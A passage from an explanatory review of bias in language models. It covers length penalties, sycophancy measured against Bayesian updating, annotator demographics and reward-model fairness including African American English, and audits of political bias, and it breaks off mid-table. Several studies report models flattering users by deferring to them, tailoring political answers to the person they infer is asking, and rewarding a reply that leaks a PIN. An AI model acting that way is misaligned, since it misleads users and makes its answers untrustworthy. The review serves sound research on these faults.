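| 50/45/5 | 7% | 13% |
| 50/5/45 | 46% | 69% |

The correction makes answers shorter in both cases. It leaves the reward for confidence unchanged, but confident answers become more common because long answers no longer compete with them as strongly. The size of the increase depends on the language model's initial behavior.

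Confidence is a plausible substitute for length because hedging adds words and reward models tend to penalise it. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, reward models ranked those answers above wrong ones about 23 percentage points less often.

To test this in training, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting four times. As λ rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Stated confidence also became a less reliable guide to whether an answer was right.

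Without the penalty, training left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the changes, though it is less clear how. Accuracy fell much more than confidence rose, and a strong penalty may have cut words that helped the model reach the right answer. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do harm by the standard of factual accuracy, but it doesn't establish that the reward for confidence caused most of that harm.

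The researchers also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out substitution. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, but different starting language models. Every score from the test answers is identical in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. After training, the correction is a clean success in the first case. In the second, quality improves but a different unwanted feature also changes. In the third, there is a harmful substitution, and in the fourth, quality falls without any substitution. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

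Developers therefore need to examine what the model writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of its answers as well as their quality. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases of this kind, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. Twelve measured an improvement in the answers that resulted from training or selection but did not check enough other features. This gap in the evidence does not mean that the methods failed.

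Length and sycophancy may be linked. The researchers studied 14,375 replies from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged at fault. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage a model to side with the user, although it did not significantly change sycophancy in the GRPO experiment.

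### How far an opinion should move an answer

A user's opinion can be evidence, and Bayes' rule determines how much it should count. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives A a probability of 60%. A user who is right about such questions 70% of the time says that the answer is B. If B is correct, the chance that the user would say so is 0.7. If A is correct, the chance that the user would mistakenly say B is 0.3. The updated probability of A is:

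P(A | user says B) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.18/0.46 ≈ 0.39

The model should switch to B, but with only moderate confidence. Lowering its confidence in its original answer to 10% would be excessive unless the user were right about 93% of the time. Keeping it at 60% would wrongly treat the user's opinion as no better than a coin toss. A test that counts every change of answer as sycophancy would penalise the model for responding correctly.

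The right response also depends on how sure the model was at first. If it had given A a probability of 95%, the same objection should lower this to 89%, and the model should keep its answer. Repeating the objection should make no difference if the user offers no new reason. A model that treated a second statement of the same opinion as new evidence would wrongly move from 39% to 22%.

The 70% is the hardest number to obtain, because in most conversations nobody knows how reliable the user is. Researchers have to find a substitute for it or choose a standard that does not need it.

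### Two measures in BASIL

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate how much a user's opinion moves a model from whether the move makes the model less rational. They asked models to estimate how likely a conversation was to end in a certain way, whether an action was moral and whether it was culturally acceptable. The models did this with no opinion in the prompt, with the opinion of a named third party, and with the same opinion from the user.

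The descriptive measure is the change in log-odds between conditions. The extra influence of the user is:

user effect = ln[p_user/(1 − p_user)] − ln[p_third/(1 − p_third)]

Here p_user and p_third are the model's estimates when the opinion comes from the user and from the third party. When the researchers asked directly for a probability, the average effect ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the smallest Llama model. If the estimate were 50% when the opinion came from the third party, these effects would make it about 52% and 76% when the same opinion came from the user.

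For GPT-4o-mini, the total shift from no opinion to the user's opinion was 0.40, but a third party's opinion alone produced 0.32 of it. Without the third-party condition, the whole shift would have looked like sycophancy.

This measure assumes that a user's opinion deserves the same weight as a stranger's. That seems reasonable when neither has special knowledge, but a user who took part in the conversation might know more about how it would end. The measure also can't show whether the model already gives the stranger too much weight.

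The normative measure tests whether a model's estimates are consistent with each other. The researchers asked each model how likely an outcome was before it saw a piece of evidence, and how likely that evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it did not. Bayes' rule combines these three numbers into the estimate the model should give after seeing the evidence. The error is the distance between that estimate and the one the model actually gives. The measure is the change in average error when the prompt includes an opinion.

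This standard tests internal consistency, so it works for moral questions that have no agreed answer, but a perfectly consistent model could still be wrong. A more serious limitation is that the calculation uses a fact about the case as evidence and leaves out the user's opinion. If the model in the earlier example had started from a consistent estimate of 60%, the benchmark would have stayed at 60% after the user spoke, and a justified move to 39% would have counted as an error of 21 percentage points. The normative measure therefore assumes that the opinion carries no information, although Atwell and colleagues say a rational agent should treat an opinion as evidence.

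They found that sycophancy increased the error when a model's estimate was already too high and usually reduced it when the estimate was too low. The first result follows from arithmetic, because they looked at cases in which the user's opinion had pushed the estimate up. They point out that the second can be an accident, since agreeing with the user may happen to cancel an unrelated mistake. For GPT-4o-mini, the error rose by 0.097 when the estimate was too high and fell by 0.104 when it was too low, while the change over all cases was only −0.012.

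The researchers also trained the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent estimates. Its user effect fell from 1.16 to 0.12, so by the descriptive measure its sycophancy almost disappeared. But the model began deferring to third parties as well. The effect of a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the total shift fell only from 1.16 to 0.78.

### What it costs to reduce sycophancy

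Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that deference to users is part of a more general process in which models revise their answers in response to new information. They gave multiple-choice questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and kept the questions the models answered correctly. They then added a claim supporting a wrong answer and varied the claim's source.

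Users influenced the models more than neutral third parties did, but much less than experts, reference works and search tools did. When the prompt stated how often a source had been right, models followed more accurate sources more often. When a user and a reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

The researchers also told the models that either the user or only a private grader would see the answer. This made little difference to how often the models followed the user, which counts against the idea that models agree in order to please a user who will see the answer. Approval could still be the original cause, since a habit learned by pleasing annotators could persist when no user will see the answer.

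If deference and useful updating are linked, reducing one may reduce the other. To test this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had first answered incorrectly and suggested the correct answers. Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so it appears far less sycophantic. But when the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, and it was also less willing to change its answer when it should have. Instructions to avoid sycophancy lowered both deference and useful updating in the same model, and the sizes of the two drops were correlated at 0.87.

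The team then looked for a shared mechanism in two smaller open models. They identified 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, that supported sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of updating on reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they used new examples of sycophancy. The two behaviours therefore share only part of their mechanism, so it may be possible to reduce one without the other.

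Fein and colleagues found a similar trade-off in reward models when they removed the direction that represents agreement with the user. On one group of tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B had endorsed a user's wrong answer in 36.5% of cases where it would otherwise have preferred the right one. Removing this direction cut that rate to 16.0%. But when the reward model was wrong and the user was right, it also cut how often the model accepted the user's answer, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

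The two studies judge agreement with the user by different standards. Fein and colleagues say that a reward model that already ranks the correct answer first should agree with every correct user and no incorrect one. Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available at the time, because a model has no access to the answer key. By their standard, a model is not at fault for following a reliable expert who happens to be wrong.

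They leave open how much weight a model should give to signals such as a user's confidence or claimed expertise, which they say depends on the model's role and the stakes. The adoption rates for the four leading models can't be used to settle this because they don't account for how sure each model was at the start. A model that was 60% sure should switch when a user who is right 70% of the time objects, but a model that was 95% sure should not.

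Researchers who recorded the model's initial probability and stated the source's accuracy could use Bayes' rule to calculate how far each answer should move. Developers would still have to decide how reliable to assume ordinary users are, and a medical assistant might need one estimate for a patient's account of their symptoms and another for the same patient's opinion about a drug.

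## Whose judgments are collected and which groups lose out

The choice of people who provide preference data can lead to sampling bias in the data and social bias in the finished system. Either can occur without the other. If men and women judge a set of answers alike, an all-male panel gives the same result as a mixed one. In a representative panel, the majority can still outvote a small group on the questions that matter most to that group.

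### Representative and balanced samples

According to *Word of the Week*, a column on data science terms, some people call data "biased" when they do not match the population, and others when the groups in them are not equal in size. Unless the groups are equally common in the population, data that are unbiased in one sense are biased in the other.

Suppose 5% of a system's users belong to a minority, and a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they prefer reply X. A representative sample contains 50 minority members. If about half of them prefer X, the standard error of that rate (the typical size of its sampling error) is √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7 percentage points. A balanced sample contains 500 minority members, which reduces the standard error to about 2 points.

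The balanced sample gives a wrong estimate for all users until the researcher reweights it. If 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority prefer X, half of the balanced sample prefers X. Counting each majority vote 1.9 times (0.95/0.5) and each minority vote 0.1 times (0.05/0.5) gives 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59, the correct rate for all users. The standard error of this estimate is about 2.1 points, compared with 1.6 for the representative sample, so the researcher loses a little precision about all users but learns far more about the minority.

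Neither sample shows how much weight the minority's view deserves. A 5% share may be reasonable for deciding which greeting users like. But members of the minority may know best whether a word insults them, and a developer could reasonably follow their judgment even if most other users disagree.

The choice of annotators also depends on their role. Coyne argues that a developer who wants to find out what harms people needs a diverse pool rather than a representative one, because people outside a group often fail to anticipate how a decision will hurt it. If annotators have authority over the system, there is also an argument for giving small groups more influence than their numbers alone would give them.

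### Calibrated scores with unequal errors

Correct estimates can still produce errors that affect some groups more than others. A well-known example is COMPAS, a score that many US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) reports that the company behind it showed the score to be calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, point out that COMPAS still produced many more false positives (people wrongly marked as likely to reoffend) among Black defendants.

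An invented example shows that both findings can be true. In each group, 80% of people with a high score reoffend and 20% of people with a low score do.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 500 | 200 |
| Low scores | 500 | 800 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 680 |
| Of these, people with a high score | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 6% |

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that this conflict is almost unavoidable. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, y the average score of those who do and x the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the group's average score equal p, so (1 − p)x + py = p. If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which requires perfect prediction.

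More data can't resolve the conflict, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more. Calibration alone is also a weak guarantee of fairness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that a decision-maker can hide deliberate discrimination behind calibrated scores by sorting people into coarse risk categories with different cut-offs for each group.

COMPAS may also have a measurement problem. Edenberg and Wood note that police presence and racial profiling lead to more rearrests of Black men. If court records count rearrests, a score can be calibrated to those records and still overstate how often Black men commit new crimes.

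### Whose opinions language models reflect

Many researchers have looked for the influence of unrepresentative annotators in models' opinions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys to compare the probabilities that nine language models gave the options with the answers of 60 demographic groups. All 60 groups matched the US public better than any of the models did, and all the models matched people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly.

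The views expressed by OpenAI's models trained with human feedback seemed to have moved closer to those of wealthier and better-educated people. This fitted OpenAI's description of its annotators, who were mostly young and college-educated and included almost nobody over 65. But OpenAI had not made public the data and annotators behind its commercial models, so Santurkar and colleagues did not conclude that the annotators had caused the pattern.

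The match with people earning under $30,000 fell from 0.801 for davinci, an early OpenAI model without feedback training, to 0.692 for text-davinci-003, a later model with it. For people earning $100,000 or more, the match fell from 0.777 to 0.708. The later model matched both groups worse, so the change was not simply a move towards the wealthy, although the match with the wealthier group fell less. Text-davinci-003 typically put over 99% of its probability on one option, so some of the decline probably reflects a sharpening like preference collapse.

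*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) found that this kind of comparison needs a further control. The researchers gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey, and the models tended to choose whichever option was labeled "A". After averaging over different orders of the options, they found that models without instruction tuning split their answers almost evenly, whatever the question.

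Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability on every question. Its similarity score is 0.95 for a group that splits 55/45 and only 0.60 for a group that splits 90/10, although neither group has influenced it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in several surveys that the groups whose answers were closest to an even split looked best represented. The same was true of instruction-trained models, although their answers varied more from question to question.

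Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, converted the scores of seven reward models into probabilities and found that they best matched the answers of people from the American South with less formal education, almost the reverse of the 2023 finding about OpenAI's models. The ranking of groups by how well they matched was similar across the seven models, with an average correlation of 0.67. Shared training data could explain this similarity, but so could some groups' answers being closer to an even split.

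*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) gave GPT-5 the highest average score of the models it tested, 0.86, and found that no model matched every country. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) cautions that such results depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions.

These opinion scores are at most indirect evidence of a sampling gap, because they contain no data on the annotators. They also don't measure unequal accuracy, since most opinion questions have no correct answer. A poor match is unfair only if a model should match each group's opinions. Santurkar and colleagues warn developers against pursuing that goal indiscriminately, because a perfect match would also reproduce people's prejudices.

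### Who chooses the model

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence because it records who gave each rating. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. For many of the conversations, the researchers encouraged participants to discuss personal values or controversial subjects, where they expected disagreement.

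For PRISM, researchers recruited 300 people each in the UK and the US to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they set quotas to give each region of the world similar representation. The average judgment of all 1,500 participants therefore doesn't represent any actual population. All the participants spoke English. A later collection, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), recruited 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

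Kirk and colleagues used the US sample to test how the choice of raters affects everyone else. They repeatedly drew a panel, found the model its members rated highest, and calculated how well that model suited other people. Because of variance, panels of 10 were more likely than panels of 100 to choose a model that people generally disliked. Sampling bias also had an effect, since panels of 100 men chose models that suited the US sample less well than those chosen by representative panels of the same size.

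Panels of 100 white people did better than representative panels for the US sample as a whole, but worse for its non-white members. Leaving a group out of the panel can therefore make that group worse off even while the average improves. Whether this is unfair depends on how much weight the average should get against the minority's loss. No panel could have pleased everyone, because even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it was among the models they saw.

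### What annotators' backgrounds predict

Annotators' backgrounds matter more for some judgments than for others. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated replies 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. Models trained on different groups' preferences also behaved differently. But in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose which action was better in everyday scenarios, and their preferences for particular traits were consistent across demographic groups.

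Even where groups differ, an annotator's background does little to predict their individual judgments. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that telling a model about annotators' backgrounds barely improved its predictions for annotators it had not seen in training. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) describes an analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, gender, income and education explained only a limited part of the variation.

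The composition of a panel still matters. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of an equally large group call a reply offensive. Group membership explains only about 1% of the variance in individual verdicts (0.0025/0.2475), so it barely helps predict what one person will say. But replacing a panel drawn from one group with a panel drawn from the other changes the average by 10 percentage points. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns against the opposite mistake, the ecological fallacy of assuming that a group's average describes each of its members.

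Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated the effect of an unbalanced annotator panel on a trained model in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. Half of their simulated population was less likely to call a tweet offensive, and half was more likely. One panel had six less sensitive annotators for every three more sensitive ones. The researchers corrected the imbalance by duplicating each label from the more sensitive annotators, so that the two groups counted equally.

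Without the correction, the model's estimates of the share of people who would find a tweet offensive were inaccurate, and the error grew as the two types became more different. The correction made the estimates about as accurate as those of a model trained on a representative panel. The unbalanced panel hardly affected accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts, because a verdict changes only when the share crosses one half. For example, if 70% of people find a tweet offensive and the panel's figure is 62%, the verdict is still "offensive".

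A reward model is more exposed to this kind of error because it learns from the share of raters who prefer each response. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70% preference gives a score difference of 0.85, while 62% gives only 0.49. A developer who checks only how often the reward model picks the majority's favourite would miss the error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that a test on new comparisons from the same kind of raters would miss it too.

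The correction worked less well for hate speech, perhaps because few tweets had that label. The simulation also favoured reweighting because the copied annotators resembled the missing ones by design, and annotators on a real panel might not.

### Reward models and African American English

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested whether 17 reward models work as well for African American English as for mainstream American English. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse reply, and used rules to translate them into African American English. After translation, the reward models picked the better reply 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

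Reward models appear to be less accurate on African American English than on mainstream English. In one case, a user asked for a partner's phone PIN. A reward model scored a refusal higher when the exchange was in mainstream English, but scored a reply that gave out a PIN higher when the exchange was in African American English. The comparison assumes that the better reply was still better after translation. Speakers who checked the translation rules rated them 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but rated the results only 3.01 for naturalness. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from awkward text rather than the dialect.

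There is weaker evidence that reward models penalise the dialect itself. All 17 gave lower scores to the translated replies than to the originals. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no significant difference. These texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, so they differ from what reward models usually score. A good test would use natural conversations written by speakers of the dialect.

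The reward models also favoured replies in mainstream English to prompts in African American English. Mire and colleagues see this as pushing speakers towards the dominant dialect, but whether the preference is unfair depends on one's view of how an assistant should reply. They cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Lower accuracy is easier to object to, because few people would want an assistant to protect private information less reliably for speakers of one dialect.

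*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) uses a different standard of fairness. It calls a reward model fair if its average reward is about the same for every group, even though each group has its own prompts. By this standard, a reward model that scores every answer correctly looks unfair if one group asks harder questions and gets worse answers.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 24 models for stereotypes. Models that scored higher on a general benchmark tended to avoid stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52) more strongly, but not stereotypes about gender (−0.37). A developer who chooses a reward model for its overall accuracy therefore can't assume that it treats every group well.

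### Whether diverse annotators make a model "less biased"

The best evidence for recruiting representative annotators comes from *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026). The researchers used sortition, the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies, to draw 145 PRISM participants who matched US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. They trained one Llama model with 8 billion parameters on this panel's preferences and another on those of all 1,394 available raters. They trained a third on everyone's preferences, weighting each rater by their chance of being drawn for the panel.

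The researchers compared the models using 75 principles for AI behaviour. About 1,000 US adults, recruited to be broadly representative, had proposed and voted on these principles. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions about the principles and ranked the models' answers. It ranked the panel's model above the model trained on everyone 61.8% of the time, and the weighted model above the model trained on everyone 52.0% of the time. These results suggest that changing whose preferences count can bring a model closer to principles that a different group of people chose.

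However, demographic representation probably doesn't explain most of the panel's advantage. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. If representation were the main cause, the weighted model should have done about as well as the panel's model. The panel's larger gain may come from the particular 145 people drawn, or from training on about a tenth as many comparisons and repeating each one about 20 times instead of twice. Shortening the panel's training did not change the ranking, but the main comparison included no model trained on 145 people drawn without quotas.

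Even the weighted model's two-point gain may have another cause. Its training gave each rater a total weight that did not depend on how many comparisons they made, while the model trained on everyone gave more influence to people who made more comparisons. Also, only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the US. The others matched Americans on traits such as age and religion but may have held different views.

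Whether a more diverse panel of annotators makes a model "less biased" also depends on the kind of fault. Recruiting people from underrepresented groups, or giving their judgments more weight, can reduce sampling bias if the groups judge answers differently and the developer wants to know what the whole population thinks. It can also reveal harms that other annotators overlook. But if the developer combines the votes by majority rule, a group that makes up 5% of the panel may still be outvoted in every disagreement. Changing the mix of annotators also doesn't correct value misspecification if the developer asks them the wrong question.

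Diverse annotators would not necessarily correct the errors with African American English either. Mire and colleagues found little of the dialect in the preference data used to train reward models, and suggest that this partly explains the models' lower accuracy on it. Recruiting many speakers of the dialect would not fill that gap if they judged only texts in mainstream English, so the developer would also need prompts and replies in the dialect.

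*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that the developers of major models virtually stopped describing their annotators' backgrounds after 2022. Without that information, people outside the company can't tell how far the annotators differed from the users or calculate the weights that would correct for the difference.

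## Measuring political bias in deployed chatbots

"Political bias" usually means a departure from neutrality, which provides neither the true value needed to define estimator bias nor the population needed to define sampling bias. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) points out that neutrality has no clear definition, so political bias can't have one either. The paper studies political ideology instead, meaning the pattern of positions that a model expresses. Researchers can compare this pattern with real people's positions without first deciding what a neutral answer would be.

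### Placing models among legislators, judges and voters

In one study, 43 language models voted on 1,221 bills as if they were members of Congress, decided 1,749 Supreme Court cases as if they were justices, and answered 46 survey questions as if they were voters. Actual members of Congress, justices, and voters had already answered the same questions. Standard methods from political science then placed models and people who gave similar answers close together on a scale.

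The models' positions depended on the comparison group. Among legislators, they were spread across most of the gap between the two parties. Among justices, they were all to the left of moderate conservatives such as John Roberts. Among voters, they were all on the Democratic side, and the most conservative were only slightly to the right of the average person who identifies weakly as a Democrat.

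The paper's main claim is that models with moderate average scores take strongly partisan positions that offset each other, as many moderate voters do. Some models fit this description. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Overall, though, the models' strongly partisan positions were mostly liberal. On a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican, the median voter is at about 0.30. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were below 0, and only about 3% were above 1.

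The study's measure of inconsistency also suggests that the models were not very moderate on the survey. The researchers scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. If a share p of the answers is conservative, the variance is 4p(1 − p). The median voter's variance was 0.79, equivalent to a 73/27 split. The models averaged 0.60, equivalent to an 82/18 split and almost the same as the average for strong partisans (0.61).

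On bills and court cases, the models sided with each party more evenly. Aldahoul and colleagues note that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is the conservative one. A model that can't identify the conservative side will agree with each side about equally often and look moderate. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares models with parties in a similar way, and its method also depends on models correctly interpreting what they are voting on.

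These scales address the objection by comparing models with a named group of people instead of a neutral standard. Survey data can show whether a model answers to the left of the median US voter. Calling the model biased also implies that it should answer like the median voter, which the data can't establish. Someone might reasonably want a chatbot to follow expert opinion instead, or to express no position.

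### What questionnaires measure

Many audits use the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that asks how far people agree with 62 statements and places them on an economic and a social scale. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues showed that models' results on this test changed significantly with the wording of the request, and that models answered differently when they could write freely instead of having to pick an option.

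Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, built on that work. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. They used each statement in its original form, in a reworded form and in a form that reversed its political meaning, and introduced each form in ten ways, such as "Give your opinion on the provided statement." This produced 30 variations, which they gave to 11 models three times each. Their measure is:

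political bias = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2

Net agreement is the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree. A model that agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20% has a net agreement of 0.5 on them. If it also agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, its net agreement on those is −0.3, and its score is (−0.3 − 0.5)/2 = −0.4, which is left of centre.

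A score of zero means that a model accepts left-wing and right-wing statements equally readily. The score depends on which statements are used. If the right-wing statements are more extreme, a person in the middle of public opinion will reject more of them and appear to lean left.

Most of the instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, scored differently on the two sets of statements. The Political Compass Test exaggerated the leaning of GPT-3.5 in particular. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support, and also that government should do more to provide for everyone. The first answer counts as right-wing and the second as left-wing, although many people hold both views.

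The introduction mattered most for base models, which have not had this training. One Llama model leaned moderately left when asked for its opinion and strongly right when asked to "please respond". In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) tested eight newer models with 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other features. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instructions, language and answer format all strongly influenced the results. Averaging over many versions of a test is more reliable than using one, but the result still depends on which versions the researcher includes.

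Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that two quizzes can give conflicting results for the same chatbot. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had moved to the right on the Political Compass Test since earlier testing, but a Pew Research Center quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal".

A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) gave six leading models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

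The request began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", which a model might read as an instruction to answer in that role. But a weaker version of the pattern also appeared when the user claimed to work for a conservative or a progressive think tank, so this ambiguity probably doesn't explain all of it.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models lean left by default partly because they assume the user is an academic who wants left-wing answers. When asked which answer the user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, even though the user had given no identity. This fits the suggestion, but a model that leans left for other reasons might also expect users to agree with it. They also note that the models that started furthest left shifted the most to the right. That correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only six models and the size of each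 shift depends partly on the starting score.

Several studies have examined whether the leaning comes from training. Faulborn and colleagues found that base models scored near zero and instruction-tuned ones further left. Aldahoul and colleagues found much the same in three pairs of models and concluded that the leaning comes mostly from the later training. However, a score near the centre doesn't show that a base model has balanced views, given the near-even splits that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. Aldahoul and colleagues' base models mostly gave the same answers when the options changed places, so they were not just picking the first option, but their answers may still have depended little on the politics of the question.

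### Forcing a choice between candidates

Forcing a model to choose can magnify its political leaning, as an October 2026 study by the research studio Convovo shows. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%.

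These percentages measure how consistent the leanings were, not how strong. A model that slightly favours the Democrat in nearly every race, and always names its first choice, will name the Democrat nearly every time. The two models agreed in less than 10% of races. They would have agreed in about 10.5% (0.92 × 0.03 + 0.08 × 0.97) if each had picked parties at its overall rate and ignored everything else about the race, so there is little sign that they were responding to the same qualities in the candidates.

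OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. This limits what the study shows about ChatGPT, but other companies' products built on the same interface could still give such answers.

### OpenAI's five axes

AI companies have designed evaluations that are closer to ordinary use. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, graded the answers on five axes and gave each a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

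| Axis | What the grader penalises | Type of standard |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's political viewpoint, beyond factual disagreement | Rule of conduct |
| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the user's political stance | Regularity, plus a rule against it |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | Rule of conduct |
| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasising one legitimate viewpoint or omitting others | Regularity, plus a rule against it |
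| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason | Rule of conduct |

Researchers could measure patterns on two axes, escalation and coverage, without deciding how a chatbot ought to behave. For escalation, they could measure how closely the slant of the answers follows the slant of the prompts. For coverage, they could measure how much space the answers give each side. Calling either pattern a fault requires a further rule, and the rule for coverage requires someone to decide which viewpoints are legitimate.

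The other three axes are rules of conduct, which a chatbot can break while treating both sides identically. A chatbot that shares its own opinions, half of them left-wing and half right-wing, breaks the rule against sharing opinions every time without leaning either way. A high score therefore doesn't indicate a political direction. Suppose one chatbot refuses 5% of requests from each side, while another refuses 8% from the left and 2% from the right. With equal numbers of requests from each side, both refuse 5% overall, but only the second treats the sides differently. Detecting this requires comparing the refusal rates for left-wing and right-wing prompts.

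OpenAI compared how its models handled prompts with different political slants. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and worse on emotionally charged ones, especially liberal ones.

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models, which is an improvement by OpenAI's standard. But OpenAI's own examples of objective answers didn't score zero, so the size of the improvement depends on how low a good answer can score. If the old model scored 0.10 and the new one 0.07, the new model would have closed 60% of the gap to example answers that score 0.05, but only a third of the gap if those answers score 0.01.

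OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. That total includes nonpolitical responses, such as recipes and computer code, so the rate among political responses could be higher. If 1% of responses were political (an assumed figure), a million responses would include 10,000 political ones, of which fewer than 100, or 1%, would show signs of bias. If only 0.1% were political, the limit would be 10%.

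These are upper limits, and the true rates could be much lower. OpenAI acknowledges that the low figure partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. Users who ask about politics would learn more from the share of political answers that show signs of bias. Since even the example answers don't score zero, "signs of bias" presumably means a score above some threshold, and a lower threshold would have given a higher rate.

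### Comparing requests from opposite sides

Another approach compares two answers with each other instead of looking for a neutral one. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, each asking for the same kind of help from opposite political perspectives. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The standard is symmetry, which some philosophers consider essential to the concept of bias. This gives the measurement a clear zero even if it is unclear what a neutral answer would be.

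| Model | Even-handedness | Mentions opposing perspectives | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
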